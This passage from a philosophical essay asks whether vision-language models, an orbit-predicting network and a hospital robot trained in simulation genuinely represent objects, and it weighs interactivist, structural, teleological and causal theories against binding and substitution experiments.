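Models that process both images and text often make such errors. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examines one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The model seems to represent colour and shape as separate parts that it can recombine, since its states for two objects are moderately similar when the objects share only one of these features. With ten colours and ten shapes, such a system needs only 20 parts, instead of a separate state for each of the 100 combinations. But in a scene with a blue trolley and a green bed, the parts for the two objects can interfere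 with each other, and the study finds that this interference causes the errors.

It can also be hard to find the vehicle for one object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model an image of a red square on the left and a blue one on the right. When they swapped the information about the squares' order by replacing the activity for the squares and for strips of the background, the model's answer switched to the wrong colour. They conclude that this information is spread over the background as well. An engineer who edited only the activity for a trolley could therefore wrongly conclude that the robot didn't use the trolley's position.

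*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) uses a method close to the substitution test, with pairs of inputs for which different ways of binding predict different answers. On descriptions of up to eight objects, models trained only on text mostly relied on an object's position in the sequence, while those also trained on images mostly matched its content. Matching by content resembles the description theory, because it finds whatever fits. Neither strategy is tracking, which requires following an object as its position and features change. Researchers would need moving scenes to test for tracking.

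### Where the rival theories disagree

Bickhard would reject some of these systems before any test. Stojanov and Kulakov, in *Interactivist approach to representation in epigenetic agents*, quote him as writing in 1998 that "no 'processing' of inputs", however complicated, can produce representation in his sense. This excludes the network that predicted orbits, since it received finished sequences and could not act on a planet. It doesn't exclude the hospital robot, which can pull a trolley and find that the trolley has not moved. But the robot's errors, like a thermostat's, may be errors only by people's standards.

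Stojanov and Kulakov built a simulated agent based on interactivism and put it in two mazes. The agent followed a built-in sequence made up of four kinds of movement, skipping any movement that a wall blocked. The sequences it carried out averaged 19.6 movements in a maze of corridors and 26.9 in an open one, and their patterns differed enough for a statistical method to group most of them by maze. A further component could use such patterns to identify which kind of maze the agent was in, which is contact in Bickhard's weak sense. The agent could produce the same sequences in a different maze with the same layout, so it would fail any test of whether its state was about one particular maze.

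Structural accounts, which rely on resemblance, and teleological ones, which rely on a history of selection, make it easier for systems that don't act to count as representing. On either account, even the orbit network could represent something, though perhaps not very accurately. But neither account alone settles what our robot's model refers to. The model would resemble an identical ward just as closely, and training on a tag that always accompanied the trolley gives no reason to prefer one to the other as the referent. A causal theorist can identify the ward by the location of the robot's camera, but the camera is in contact with both the tag and the trolley, so this contact doesn't settle which of them the robot represents.

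The disagreement is therefore partly about which tests matter most. For Bickhard, a system without anticipations doesn't represent at all, whatever a probe can read from it. A teleological theorist would look mainly at what training rewarded, and a causal theorist at what happens when objects change places. Rodney Brooks's robots from around 1990 show why it helps to run more than one test. Brooks said that he did without representation because "the world is its own best model". According to Müller, one of his robots, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away, while another, Toto, built a simple map as it wandered. Changing the echo signal would change where Allen went, but that alone would be no reason to attribute anticipations to it. Toto's map is a better candidate for representation, since it could in principle be wrong about where a corridor leads and still be a map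 of that building.

### An agent trained in simulation

Engineers often train robots in simulation, where a collision does no harm. Suppose T developed in a virtual ward. T might have referred to a simulated trolley, to states of the computer program, or to nothing.

If the agent could act in the virtual ward, it is hard to defend the claim that its internal state refers to nothing. The simulator stores a position and a mass for each trolley and uses them to calculate what the agent's camera shows and what happens when the agent pulls one. These stored values are a common source of the agent's readings. The agent has contact with something, because it can be wrong about the mass, detect the error and correct its record.

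A substitution test can help settle whether T refers to a simulated trolley or a program state, which is a version of the problem of depth. If the engineers move the trolley's data to another part of memory without changing the virtual ward, the agent will carry on with the same trolley, so T doesn't track particular memory cells. If they then swap the positions of two simulated trolleys while the agent watches, T stays with the assigned one. One can still say that a simulated trolley is only a pattern in a running program and that T refers to this pattern, just as a thought about a wave isn't about the particular drops of water that make it up.

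The agent also does not mistake the pattern for a steel trolley. It has never encountered steel, and its anticipations about pulling and turning come true in the simulation. But if a robot learned in a real ward and someone then secretly connects it to a simulator, it misdescribes the simulated trolley as a real one, because it expects to find what it has always found.

The orbit network's internal states more plausibly refer to nothing. Each training sequence came from a simulated solar system, but the network couldn't act on that system or look again to check an earlier reading. Training rewarded it for predicting coordinates, whether or not they came from a planet. If an astronomer entered measurements of Mars, the network's output could refer to Mars derivatively, through her, much as a language model's words can refer through the people who used them before. But its internal states would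 be the same as for a simulated planet with the same coordinates.

The hardest moment to judge is when the engineers install the agent trained in simulation in a real robot. As soon as the robot starts tracking a steel trolley, T is causally linked to that trolley. But if the agent's history determines what kind of thing T represents, T represents simulated trolleys, and the robot is in the same position as Oscar on his first morning on Twin Earth. The engineers' intention that T represent real trolleys explains why they built the simulation, but on most of these theories it does not determine what the robot's own states are about.

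Suppose the simulated wheels always turned freely, and the first real trolley has a wheel that sticks. The robot pulls, the trolley swings to one side, and the prediction fails. If the robot keeps hold of this trolley, adjusts its pull and still takes it to the right floor, it has passed the misdescription test with an object unlike any in its training. We can say the robot was wrong about this trolley without first deciding whether T stands for steel trolleys, simulated ones or both. What T stands for may change as the robot works in the ward, because it will then be correcting its predictions against real trolleys.
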